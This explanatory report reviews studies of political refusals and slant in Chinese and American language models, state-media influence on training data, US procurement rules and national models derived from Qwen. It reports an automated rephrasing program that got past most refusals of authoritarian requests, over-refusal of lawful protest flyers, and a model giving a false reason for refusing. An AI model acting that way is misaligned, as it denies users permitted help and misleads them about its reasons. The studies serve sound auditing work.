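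Some models answered but got the facts completely wrong. DeepSeek did so about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models and about 8% for the Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answer described Chinese internet controls without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Some of the errors may come from a lack of training data, since models also invent facts about subjects that rarely appear in it.

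Censored training text might also explain the refusals, so Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English. The models refused more often in Chinese, as expected if censored text played a role, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two countries' models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about Deng Xiaoping or the charity law. That counts against the idea that the Chinese models were simply worse at answering questions.

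ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models, and the version tested was released before the 2023 measures took effect. This could mean that the measures worked, but ChatGLM also originated in academia, which may have made its developers more permissive. Pan and Xu warn that their study cannot establish that regulation caused the refusals.

### The same protest in Qingdao and in Porto

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models more precisely. They wrote requests from an ordinary citizen and changed only the place, so a model's general caution can't explain why it refuses one version and not another. In one request, the citizen wants help organising a peaceful, lawful protest in Zhengzhou and Qingdao about the Chinese government's protest zones. Other versions move the protest to Lisbon and Porto, or to two fictional towns.

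The four large Chinese models tested (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of English-language requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in fictional towns. For example, Kimi gave a citizen of a Canadian city a practical plan for a petition but referred a citizen of a Chinese city to official channels.

Liu and colleagues also varied what the citizen wanted to do. Half the requests were for help bringing people together, for instance in a petition, boycott or strike, and half were for help with something the citizen could do alone, such as writing an opinion piece. In each half, some citizens supported the government's policy and others opposed it. The table shows how often the four Chinese models refused.

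| | Acting alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused requests to organise pro-government rallies more often than requests to criticise the government alone. On average, organising others raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, and opposing the government raised it by 15. These figures combine all three settings, so they include rallies in support of the Portuguese government.

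The pattern resembles censorship on Chinese social media. Liu and colleagues draw on 2013 research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that censors left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that could lead to collective action. A government worried about crowds has some reason to distrust even supportive ones, because people who have learned to organise could later turn against it.

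Some of the effect may come from a general reluctance to help organise anything. Asking for help organising a non-political event, such as a charity book drive, raised refusals by 8 points. The increase was about 19 points larger for political events, but with only four Chinese models, the stricter of two statistical tests could not rule out chance.

The averages also conceal large differences between companies.

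| Model | Refused, set in China | Refused, set abroad | Effect of organising others (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 |

DeepSeek showed no sign of the collective-action effect. It refused nearly every request about China, whether the citizen wanted to write an article or lead a march. All four models treated China differently from other countries, so that finding is more secure than the collective-action one. American models showed weaker versions of both effects.

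The models sometimes refuse requests for solitary criticism that they correctly distinguish from organising. When Liu and colleagues had the models classify the requests in Chinese, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi labelled solitary criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. Yet in English these models refused about a fifth of the requests they had labelled non-mobilising. Doubao would not classify most of the requests about political organising in China. Companies may restrict too much because they risk more by helping with a forbidden request than by refusing a permitted one. Safety training on related harms, or the training data, could also cause the excess refusals, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

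Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese. Organising others mattered about as much as before, at 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries fell from 62 points to just under 20. The gap shrank partly because the models deflected in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% in English, for example by hedging heavily or pointing to official channels. Counting deflections as failures to help widens the gap to 32 points. Auditors who counted only refusals would therefore miss much of the restriction in Chinese.

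Two AI reviewers classified the answers, which could be a weakness, but they agreed closely with people who checked a sample of 480. The tests used each company's own service, so they can't show how much of the behaviour comes from the model and how much from filters around it.

### Why the overall gap depends on the comparison

Liu and colleagues also compared Chinese and American models' refusals more generally, using a different set of requests. Half of the requests would help an authoritarian government or an aspiring dictator, for example by manipulating an election or planning a coup. The other half were similarly harmful but non-political, such as hacking. The gap in refusal rates between the Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests.

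That result depends heavily on two permissive American models. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused 21% of the political requests and GPT-4o refused 60%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 90% and 88%, within the Chinese models' range of 79% to 97%. Without Gemini and GPT-4o, the 18-point difference disappears. Even with all eight models, randomly shuffling the national labels produced a difference at least as large 24% of the time.

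A high refusal rate on these requests isn't evidence of censorship either, since most people would want a model to refuse to help plan a coup. Pan and Xu found a much larger national gap partly because they asked for information about Chinese politics, which the American models they tested almost never refused to give. A figure for how much more Chinese models refuse is therefore not very informative without the questions and the list of models.

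A model that often refuses requests can still be easy to get around. In a separate test on authoritarian requests, Liu and colleagues used a program to rephrase the requests each model had refused. In English, the program eventually got an answer to 74.5% of the requests the Chinese models had refused and 41% of those the American models had refused. These results are preliminary, and the rates for individual models ranged from 8% for Claude to 87.5% for DeepSeek.

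### Official language in answers about other countries

CEIAS tested whether Chinese political language also appears in answers about the rest of the world. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects from food to surveillance. Claude then scored how far each answer discussed China instead of the place it was asked about.

When CEIAS asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon moved on to the leadership of the Communist Party and "a community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi Jinping's slogans. Excluding Taiwan, CEIAS found that 551 of 5,760 answers, just under 10%, drifted substantially from the question in this way. On sensitive topics, the rate was about one in three for Kimi and one in four for DeepSeek. The rate depended much more on the topic than on the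 country, and whether the country was friendly or hostile to China made little difference.

The models usually gave normal answers to questions about food and geography, unless they were about Taiwan. Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwanese cuisine began with the assertion that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. Of the 160 answers about Taiwan, 81% contained significant official messaging.

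CEIAS then repeated the test in Mandarin. The table shows how often material about China substantially displaced the answer on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

Much of Qwen's score probably comes from one question, about each country's policy towards Taiwan, which it failed 86% of the time in English.

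These percentages are rough because an AI did the scoring and each model answered each question only once in each language. CEIAS also reached the models through OpenRouter, where the hosting companies may add their own instructions or run altered versions. CEIAS didn't test any non-Chinese models, so there is no baseline for how often the scorer would flag an ordinary answer.

The rise in Mandarin is harder to dismiss, because CEIAS used the same models, topics and scoring method in both languages. It may also help explain why the gap between China and foreign countries was narrower in Liu and colleagues' Chinese-language test. If Chinese models become less helpful about every country's politics when they answer in Chinese, China will stand out less.

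### Differences between Chinese models

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tests whether models will write propaganda for foreign governments, also provides newer evidence on how much the models differ. As a check, it asked them for social media posts supporting 50 uncontroversial political facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. It asked for each post in four ways.

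| Model | Wrote posts on uncontroversial facts | Wrote posts critical of China | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 |

No Western model fell by more than 18 points, so GLM 5.2 was well within the Western range. The two DeepSeek models differed by 23 points on the China-critical posts, even though they come from the same company.

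Some of Kimi's result comes from Moonshot's filter, which blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests before the model could answer. A ministry running its own copy of Kimi would not have this filter.

Quelle and colleagues tested only in English, so GLM 5.2 may be less open in Chinese. There is good reason to suspect this, because the earlier GLM-5 had the lowest failure rate of CEIAS's four models in English but a 62% failure rate in Mandarin.

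### How much do the rules explain?

The subjects that Chinese models avoid match the official list of risks fairly well, especially on separatism and threats to social stability. There is also direct evidence that the regulator makes companies act on the list. After a campaign against the misuse of AI that began in April 2025, the CAC reported that companies including 360 had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content, according to Pan and Xu. Censored training data could explain why a model knows little about a banned protest. It less convincingly explains why Kimi will plan a petition in Canada but not in China, because the task is the same.

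The rules don't explain why GLM 5.2 writes posts that DeepSeek won't, since both developers are Chinese and face the same regulator. The standard requires test questions in every language a service supports, so it doesn't exempt English. But companies write their own questions and keyword lists, and can run a different service for foreigners. Much of the variation between Chinese models probably comes from such decisions, which outsiders can't see.

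A government considering a Chinese model would therefore need to test that particular model, preferably in the languages its citizens use.

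## Do American models carry political restrictions too?

Some American models carry political restrictions too. Several are far less likely to write criticism of authoritarian governments than of democratic ones, and the leading American models describe China's leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. No American law is known to require either pattern. The US government sets political requirements for the models its agencies buy, but these are much narrower than China's rules.

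### Protest flyers and satirical limericks

The most direct test is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent group of experts, funded by Meta through a trust, that rules on Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 it tested ten models, eight American and two from DeepSeek. It asked each to make a protest flyer criticising a leader, institution or government, and to write a limerick mocking the same target.

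The targets came from ten places, of which five actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board sent every request in English from an internet address in Australia, and switched off the cloud companies' optional filters so that they couldn't cause the refusals.

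On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer ones. The gap remains without the DeepSeek models, since the Board's figures imply averages of about 34% and 16% for the eight American models. The table shows eight of the ten models.

| Model | Refused, freer countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
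| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Some of the results for individual leaders are starker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer about each of Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and the king of Thailand, but wrote every flyer requested about Donald Trump and King Charles. Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer about Xi and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. Five attempts per leader is not many, and the size of the overall gap is uncertain because the sample covers only ten places. The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were about nine times higher for the restrictive countries, with a plausible range of about 3 to 27.

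The gap disappeared when the Board made other kinds of requests. For both groups of countries, the models refused 41% of requests for a yes-or-no opinion and more than 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence.

Models that refuse to write a flyer don't necessarily give favourable opinions of the government. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a favourable answer about China's leaders and institutions in one of the 31 cases where it answered, and Grok did so in one of 60. DeepSeek-V3.2 was favourable all 60 times.

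### The reasons the models gave

In some refusals, the models cited local law. Gemini 3 Pro would not criticise the Thai king because of Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy. Llama warned that criticising leaders could be illegal in China. In other refusals, the models mentioned danger. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, said that a flyer about the Chinese government might put people at risk.

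Models also cited policies that they didn't follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make a flyer about Turkey's President Erdoğan on the grounds that it didn't target any political figure, "regardless of country", but it made one about Trump. A user who believed this explanation would wrongly think the rule applied to everyone. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

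### State media in the training text

A model can also absorb a government's views without anyone intending it. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how this could happen with Chinese state media.

They began with CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They compared its nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese government had either scripted for newspapers or circulated through Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article to suggest copying.

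About 3.1 million documents matched, which is only 1.64% of the total but 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain leaders and political institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this material by blocking those sites.

American companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They took 1,000 phrases typical of Chinese state media, each 20 words long, gave older GPT and Claude models the first half of each, and asked them to continue. The models reproduced the second half exactly or almost exactly for 3% to 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did with common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

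Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Meta's Llama 2, whose original training data included very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect.

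When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy. The original model and a version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both called it an autocracy. Scripted news in Chinese also changed the model's answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and smaller in Korean, because models break text in these languages into some of the same pieces as Chinese text. Chinese state media could therefore affect the answers a Japanese ministry gets even if none of its users write in Chinese.

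The experiment shows that state media can shift a model, but not how far state media has shifted GPT or Claude. The scripted articles came at the end of Llama's training, and text used late in training tends to have more influence.

### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should be more favourable to China's government when people ask in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, translated the answers, and had nine research assistants compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75% of the time. When AI models judged the answers instead, the figure ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet 3 to 88% for Claude Opus 3. For questions that weren't about China, the assistants' figure was 53%, close to chance,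 so GPT-3.5 wasn't just more positive about everything in Chinese.

These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model could score 88% through small differences in tone.

The researchers then ran a similar test on 37 other countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its media should have a large influence on what models learn in that language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the models described its government more favourably in the national language than in English.

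This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. But the pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. It also appeared only on questions about the country concerned, which counts against the idea that models are just less critical in some languages.

The problem may be worst in languages with little text online. In Uyghur, for example, state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). If a government controls the press, American models may already repeat its views in the national language, and its critics may find the models less useful in that language than in English.

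### Do newer models do the same?

The Nature paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and companies have since retired most of the models it covers. The researchers therefore repeated their tests in 2026. Their *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

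The link with press freedom also held. The less free a country's press was, the more the models tended to favour its government in the local language. Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

Unlike the old tests, the new ones leave out any question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 24% of the questions in the Chinese–English comparison, so its result covers only the questions it answered. The newer models also reproduced more state-media phrases than the older ones, but some of the increase may come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models were explicitly told to continue the text and could write longer replies, which gave them more chances to produce a match.

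Other researchers have found the same language effect. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models, from China and elsewhere, were more pro-China in Mandarin. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found that models that process images as well as text used the Chinese state's framing in about 16% of their answers to Chinese prompts, compared with 6% in English. However, the models refused slightly less often in Chinese.

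An American model answering in Chinese is still very different from DeepSeek. The Nature paper found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be the most pro-China of its nine models in both English and Chinese. DeepSeek's answers changed relatively little between the two languages because even in English it described the Chinese system as a "whole-process people's democracy". A small gap between languages can therefore mean that a model is slanted in both.

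### Absorbed text, caution or rules?

The text that models absorb in training is the best explanation for the difference between languages. The difference appears in models from competing companies in both countries, and the Llama experiment shows how training text could produce it.

Training data is a poor explanation for the refused flyers. Gemini 3 Flash refused none of them and Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of those for the restrictive countries, yet Google probably trained both models on much of the same text. A difference in post-training seems a more likely cause.

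The developers' caution explains more of the refusals than local laws do. Taiwan has robust protections for free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four freer countries. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer about Erdoğan, even though Turkey punishes criticism of its leaders. Some models appear to have learned to avoid subjects that seem sensitive, regardless of local law.

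Concern for the user's safety probably plays a part too. Of the answers that said there were no good reasons to protest, 57% mentioned risk when the government was restrictive, compared with 12% for the freer countries. The Oversight Board objects that a model might refuse to help demonstrators criticise Saudi Arabia in Brisbane, where doing so is legal. But the Board's flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country being criticised, so a model could reasonably have assumed that the user was in Riyadh, where protesting is dangerous. A fairer test would also have asked for a flyer for a protest in Brisbane. Most models refused fewer of the requests for limericks, which mentioned no protest.

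There is little evidence that deliberate political rules explain the American models' refusals, and the Board could not determine the cause. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight and colleagues say they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence models through their media, though they expect some to try. This lack of evidence is limited reassurance, because outsiders don't know how AI companies handle government requests to change a model's answers. By contrast, Chinese regulations are a good explanation for at least DeepSeek's answers about China.

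### Washington's neutrality order

The US government also sets political requirements for the language models it buys. The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* tells federal agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. President Trump signed it on 23 July 2025, the same day he created the AI export programme. The first principle, "truth-seeking", means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means not slanting answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must also not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, according to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025).

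Few people would object to a truthful and neutral model, but someone has to decide what counts as neutral. The order's one example of a dogma is a cause that Trump's opponents tend to support. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has reason to worry more about appearing too progressive than too conservative.

The order's implementation has been milder than its title suggests. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), to include the two principles in new contracts for language models. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, this guidance doesn't ban any particular model. It mainly makes sellers explain how they built, trained and modified their models. It exempts national security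 systems and models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licences. Agencies shouldn't demand a model's weights, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). By May 2026 at least one department, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026), had made the requirements mandatory for its purchases.

The order applies only to federal purchasing, but it could affect foreign users too. If a company trains one model for all its customers, a change made for an American agency would also reach foreign governments that use the model. The Oversight Board's test can't show whether this has happened, because it didn't compare models from before and after the order or cover the subjects that concern the White House.

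### Claims of even-handedness

American developers also set their own political standards. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed and reported a score of 94% on its own evaluation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). xAI's policy puts more weight on letting users decide what they get. This may be why Grok almost never refused to give a political opinion, while the Claude models often offered several perspectives instead.

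Anthropic's score and the Board's results can both be right. A model could treat both sides of a tax debate equally well and still write flyers about Trump but not about Xi. For a government outside the United States, fairness between its own parties and towards its neighbours may matter more than fairness between Republicans and Democrats. A developer's overall score is little evidence of that kind of fairness unless the test covered that country's politics.

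### How do the two countries' rules compare?

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China |
| Political demand | Truthful and ideologically neutral answers | "Core socialist values", with minimum refusal rates on some subjects |
| Cost of failing | No federal sale | No public launch, for services that could shape opinion |
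| What is public | The order and purchasing guidance; some companies' principles | The regulations, technical standards and pass marks |
| What stays private | Most training data and the detailed reasons for refusals | Most training data, keyword lists and companies' test questions |

The most important difference is that American companies have to meet the neutrality principles only when they sell to the federal government, while Chinese companies have to follow the content rules to offer any chatbot to the Chinese public. Claude's refusal to criticise Xi appears to be Anthropic's choice or an accident of training, so Anthropic could change it without asking Washington, but DeepSeek isn't free to make the same change in China.

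China is more open than American companies about some of its requirements. It publishes the pass marks that models must meet, whereas no American company explains in its published principles why a model would mock King Charles but not the king of Thailand. Some companies do publish other limits. OpenAI, for example, publishes limits on how far it will adapt a model for a particular country.

Foreign users have little power to contest political restrictions in either system. The American order governs contracts between agencies and their suppliers, so it gives a user in Jakarta no right to complain about a slanted answer. Chinese regulators want DeepSeek to stay silent on Tiananmen, so a user who objects to that silence is objecting to government policy. The Oversight Board wants companies to disclose how they respond to governments' requests and to tell users when a law or policy has caused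 a refusal, which would at least let users see what they are objecting to.

Users can also switch models. The Board's results suggest that this would often work, since Grok and Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer that Claude refused. A foreign government has more leverage than an individual because it can copy the American approach and require suppliers to explain, before it signs a contract, how they trained and modified their models.

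## Do national models inherit the politics of the foreign models they are built on?

Some national models do inherit these politics. Researchers have found Beijing's official positions in Japanese, Malaysian and Singaporean models that developers adapted from Qwen or DeepSeek. But inheritance isn't automatic. Two of the four Japanese models in the most systematic test refused nothing. Almost all of this evidence concerns Chinese base models, so it can't show whether models built on Meta's Llama inherit American restrictions in the same way.

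### Three ways to make a national model

A developer can train a model from scratch, starting with random weights and choosing all the training text, as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute did with Falcon. Such a model contains no foreign company's post-training, but foreign views can still enter through the text, since Chinese state media content is widespread in the web pages that developers use for training.

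Continued pre-training is cheaper. The developer takes weights that another company has trained and trains the model to predict more text, mostly in the local language. This improves its grammar, vocabulary and local knowledge. The developer then usually adds some post-training so the model works as an assistant.

The cheapest way to build a national model is to change only the post-training of an existing one. The developer trains it on new examples of good answers and leaves its earlier training unchanged.

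Anyone who takes the second or third route also has to decide which version of the model to start from. Companies such as Alibaba often publish a model twice, once after pre-training and again after the post-training that turns it into a chatbot. A national developer who starts from the chat version also inherits that post-training, which could greatly affect the new model's politics. In Bladon and Bent's test, for example, only the chat version of Qwen 2.5 clearly favoured China.

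### The Korean dispute over what counts as "from scratch"

South Korea's government wants models of the first kind, and its competition for public support led to an argument about which entries qualified. In January 2026, critics pointed out similarities between three of the five entries and Chinese models.

The three cases differed. The head of another Korean AI company alleged that Upstage had derived its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage presented its training records in public, and the accuser apologised. SK Telecom faced questions about code that resembled DeepSeek's, but that code only runs the model and contains no trained weights. Naver had used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, including its trained weights. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that a language model can process. Naver defended the reuse as an engineering choice.

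The science ministry dropped Naver from the competition later that month. It allowed entrants to use open-source designs and tools but required them, at a minimum, to start with blank weights and do the training themselves.

The ministry's rule is a reasonable test of technical independence, but it doesn't reliably detect political inheritance. Using a vision encoder broke the rule, even though an encoder is unlikely to pass on views about Taiwan. A model trained from blank weights on Qwen's outputs would seem to meet the ministry's minimum condition, yet it could still end up with Qwen's political positions.

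### Singapore's SEA-LION

Singapore has tried all three routes with SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, develops the models. SEA-LION is one of two national language models in a S$70 million government programme, according to Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*.

| SEA-LION version | Foreign starting point | What AI Singapore added |
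|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | All the training |
| 2 | Meta's Llama 3 | Continued pre-training |
| 3, Gemma version | Google's Gemma 2 | Continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens |
| 4, Qwen version | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | Continued pre-training on about 100 billion tokens, then post-training |
| 4.5, Qwen version | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B | Post-training only |

The first two rows come from AI Singapore's list of its models, and the third from Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*.

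The Qwen version of SEA-LION attracted the most attention. AI Singapore had added Qwen to the models it builds on, though TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented this as a change of supplier. AI Singapore also built a version 4 on Google's Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reported that by early 2026 SEA-LION had versions on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, an open Swiss model.

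Regional text makes up a small share of the training data for the Qwen version of Singapore's Sea-Lion model. Alibaba had trained the base model on 36 trillion tokens, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model*. The roughly 100 billion regional tokens added later equal about 0.3% of that.

Those pages probably had a disproportionate effect because they came late in training. Waight and colleagues shifted Llama 2 with only a few thousand articles, but those articles were about Chinese politics. AI Singapore sampled its text from a collection in Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Filipino, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese (*Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*, 2025). Training on such text can make a model much better at Thai without changing what it learned about Xinjiang.

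Post-training may matter more. AI Singapore used about 8 million question-and-answer pairs, and their effect on the model's politics would depend on how many were about politics. It publishes datasets on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, so outsiders can look at some of what it used.

AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes how version 4.5, from May 2026, was made using distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a "teacher" model's answers, and "model merging", which combines the weights of several models into one. The teacher was a much larger Qwen model, so both the starting model and the teacher came from Alibaba. If the training questions included political ones, version 4.5 would have learned to answer them more like Qwen. The description doesn't show that this happened, but the regional label is no evidence that Alibaba's influence has shrunk.

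### What the leaderboard tests

Alibaba Cloud advertised in *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* that the Qwen version of SEA-LION 4 ranked first among open models below 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages.

*SEA-HELM* (2025) groups its tests under five headings: standard language tasks, chatbot skills such as following instructions, regional linguistics, regional culture, and safety. The tasks include translation, summarising and reasoning about cause and effect. One cultural test has 150 handwritten questions about knowledge and values that Filipinos share. In the safety test, the model labels text as clean, abusive or hateful, according to slides by AI Singapore (2025).

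None of the listed tasks tests whether a model refuses or slants answers about politics. A model could therefore top the table for its Tamil and its knowledge of Filipino customs while repeating Beijing's position on the South China Sea, where several Southeast Asian governments have rival claims. The high score is good evidence that local training improved the model's language skills, but it doesn't show whether the model inherited the politics of the one it was built on.

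AI Singapore also warns that it has not aligned version 4.5 for safety and tells users to do their own safety training. It offers a separate family of filter models, SEA-Guard. Its head of partnerships told Thian that these recognise toxicity, self-harm and other unsafe content from a Southeast Asian point of view. Such filters could make a chatbot more cautious, but they can't supply an answer the underlying model has declined to give.

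### Filters stay behind, but trained behaviour travels

Whether a national model inherits a restriction depends on how the original developer imposed it. A ministry that downloads the model's weights gets the effects of the developer's training, but not the developer's filters or hidden instructions.

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the filters. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbot services in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeating each one five times. They also decrypted the traffic between the services and their own browser to see what the services sent as well as what appeared on the screen.

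The services blocked material when the question arrived, after a web search, and while sending the answer to the user. In one case, Qwen named Xi Jinping when asked who leads China. The full answer reached the user's computer, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content. The service rather than the model blocked the answer, so a ministry running its own copy of the model would presumably have received it.

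| Service | Questions blocked at least once, English | Simplified Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% |

Ablove and colleagues note that the open-source equivalents of the services don't have these filters. Their figures date from 2025, and all five companies have changed their products since. The filters on answers were also inconsistent. Of the 349 cases in which a service blocked the answer to a question at least once, it did so all five times in only 29. Someone who tried a question once on a company's website could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the website, and would learn even less about the model's weights.

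The table leaves out refusals the model wrote itself, so a service with a light filter may still refuse many questions. Doubao blocked the fewest questions here, but a later version refused nearly every request set in China in Liu and colleagues' test.

Trained behaviour is much harder to remove. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training alters the same weights that store the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate part to delete. This contradicts the common idea that post-training is a removable filter around a neutral core.

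In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected political questions that DeepSeek-R1 refused and other models answered. They concluded that choices in R1's training probably caused the refusals. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers to 646 sensitive questions. The reasoning often contained material that the answer omitted or reworded, which is hard to explain by missing training data alone.

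Differences between versions of R1 also suggest that post-training is responsible. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues found almost no official messaging in R1-Zero, an experimental version that skipped much of the usual post-training, but some of the highest levels in R1-0528, a later release.

A model can give more restricted answers when downloaded than on its developer's website. Colville and colleagues tested Kimi K2 Thinking both as a downloaded model and on Moonshot's international website, where it could search the internet. The downloaded version followed the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The website gave balanced answers to some of the same questions, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch, but cut others off partway through. The researchers think web access explains the difference, but they couldn't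 confirm it. If they are right, a ministry that runs Kimi offline for security reasons avoids Moonshot's filter but loses the foreign sources that offset the model's training.

### Japanese models built on Qwen

*Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) provides the best available count of refusals in derivative models. It identifies 19 open models that six companies in Japan had made from Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025. Together, the models had been downloaded about 133,500 times. A Japanese government project had registered some of them as "domestic base models".

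Ito and Takaguchi tested four of these, from three companies, alongside 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's older Llama models. The 300 questions came from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help companies meet the national safety rules. The questions covered overthrowing the state, harming national security or image, and separatism. Ito and Takaguchi asked every question in Chinese and searched the answers for stock phrases. They counted phrases such as "I cannot answer" as refusals and openings such as "As an AI language model" as reservations.

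| Models | Refusals or reservations |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| 4 Japanese derivatives, average | 11.7% |
| Derivative A | 0% |
| Derivative B | 0% |
| Derivative C | 11% |
| Derivative D | 35.7% |
| 4 Llama models, average | 5.8% |

The derivatives differed too much for their average to describe any of them well. Derivative D behaved much like a Chinese model. Derivatives A and B never used the stock phrases, although every Qwen model in the test used them on at least 29.7% of the questions. Derivative C refused less often than one of the Llama models, which had a refusal rate of 21.3%.

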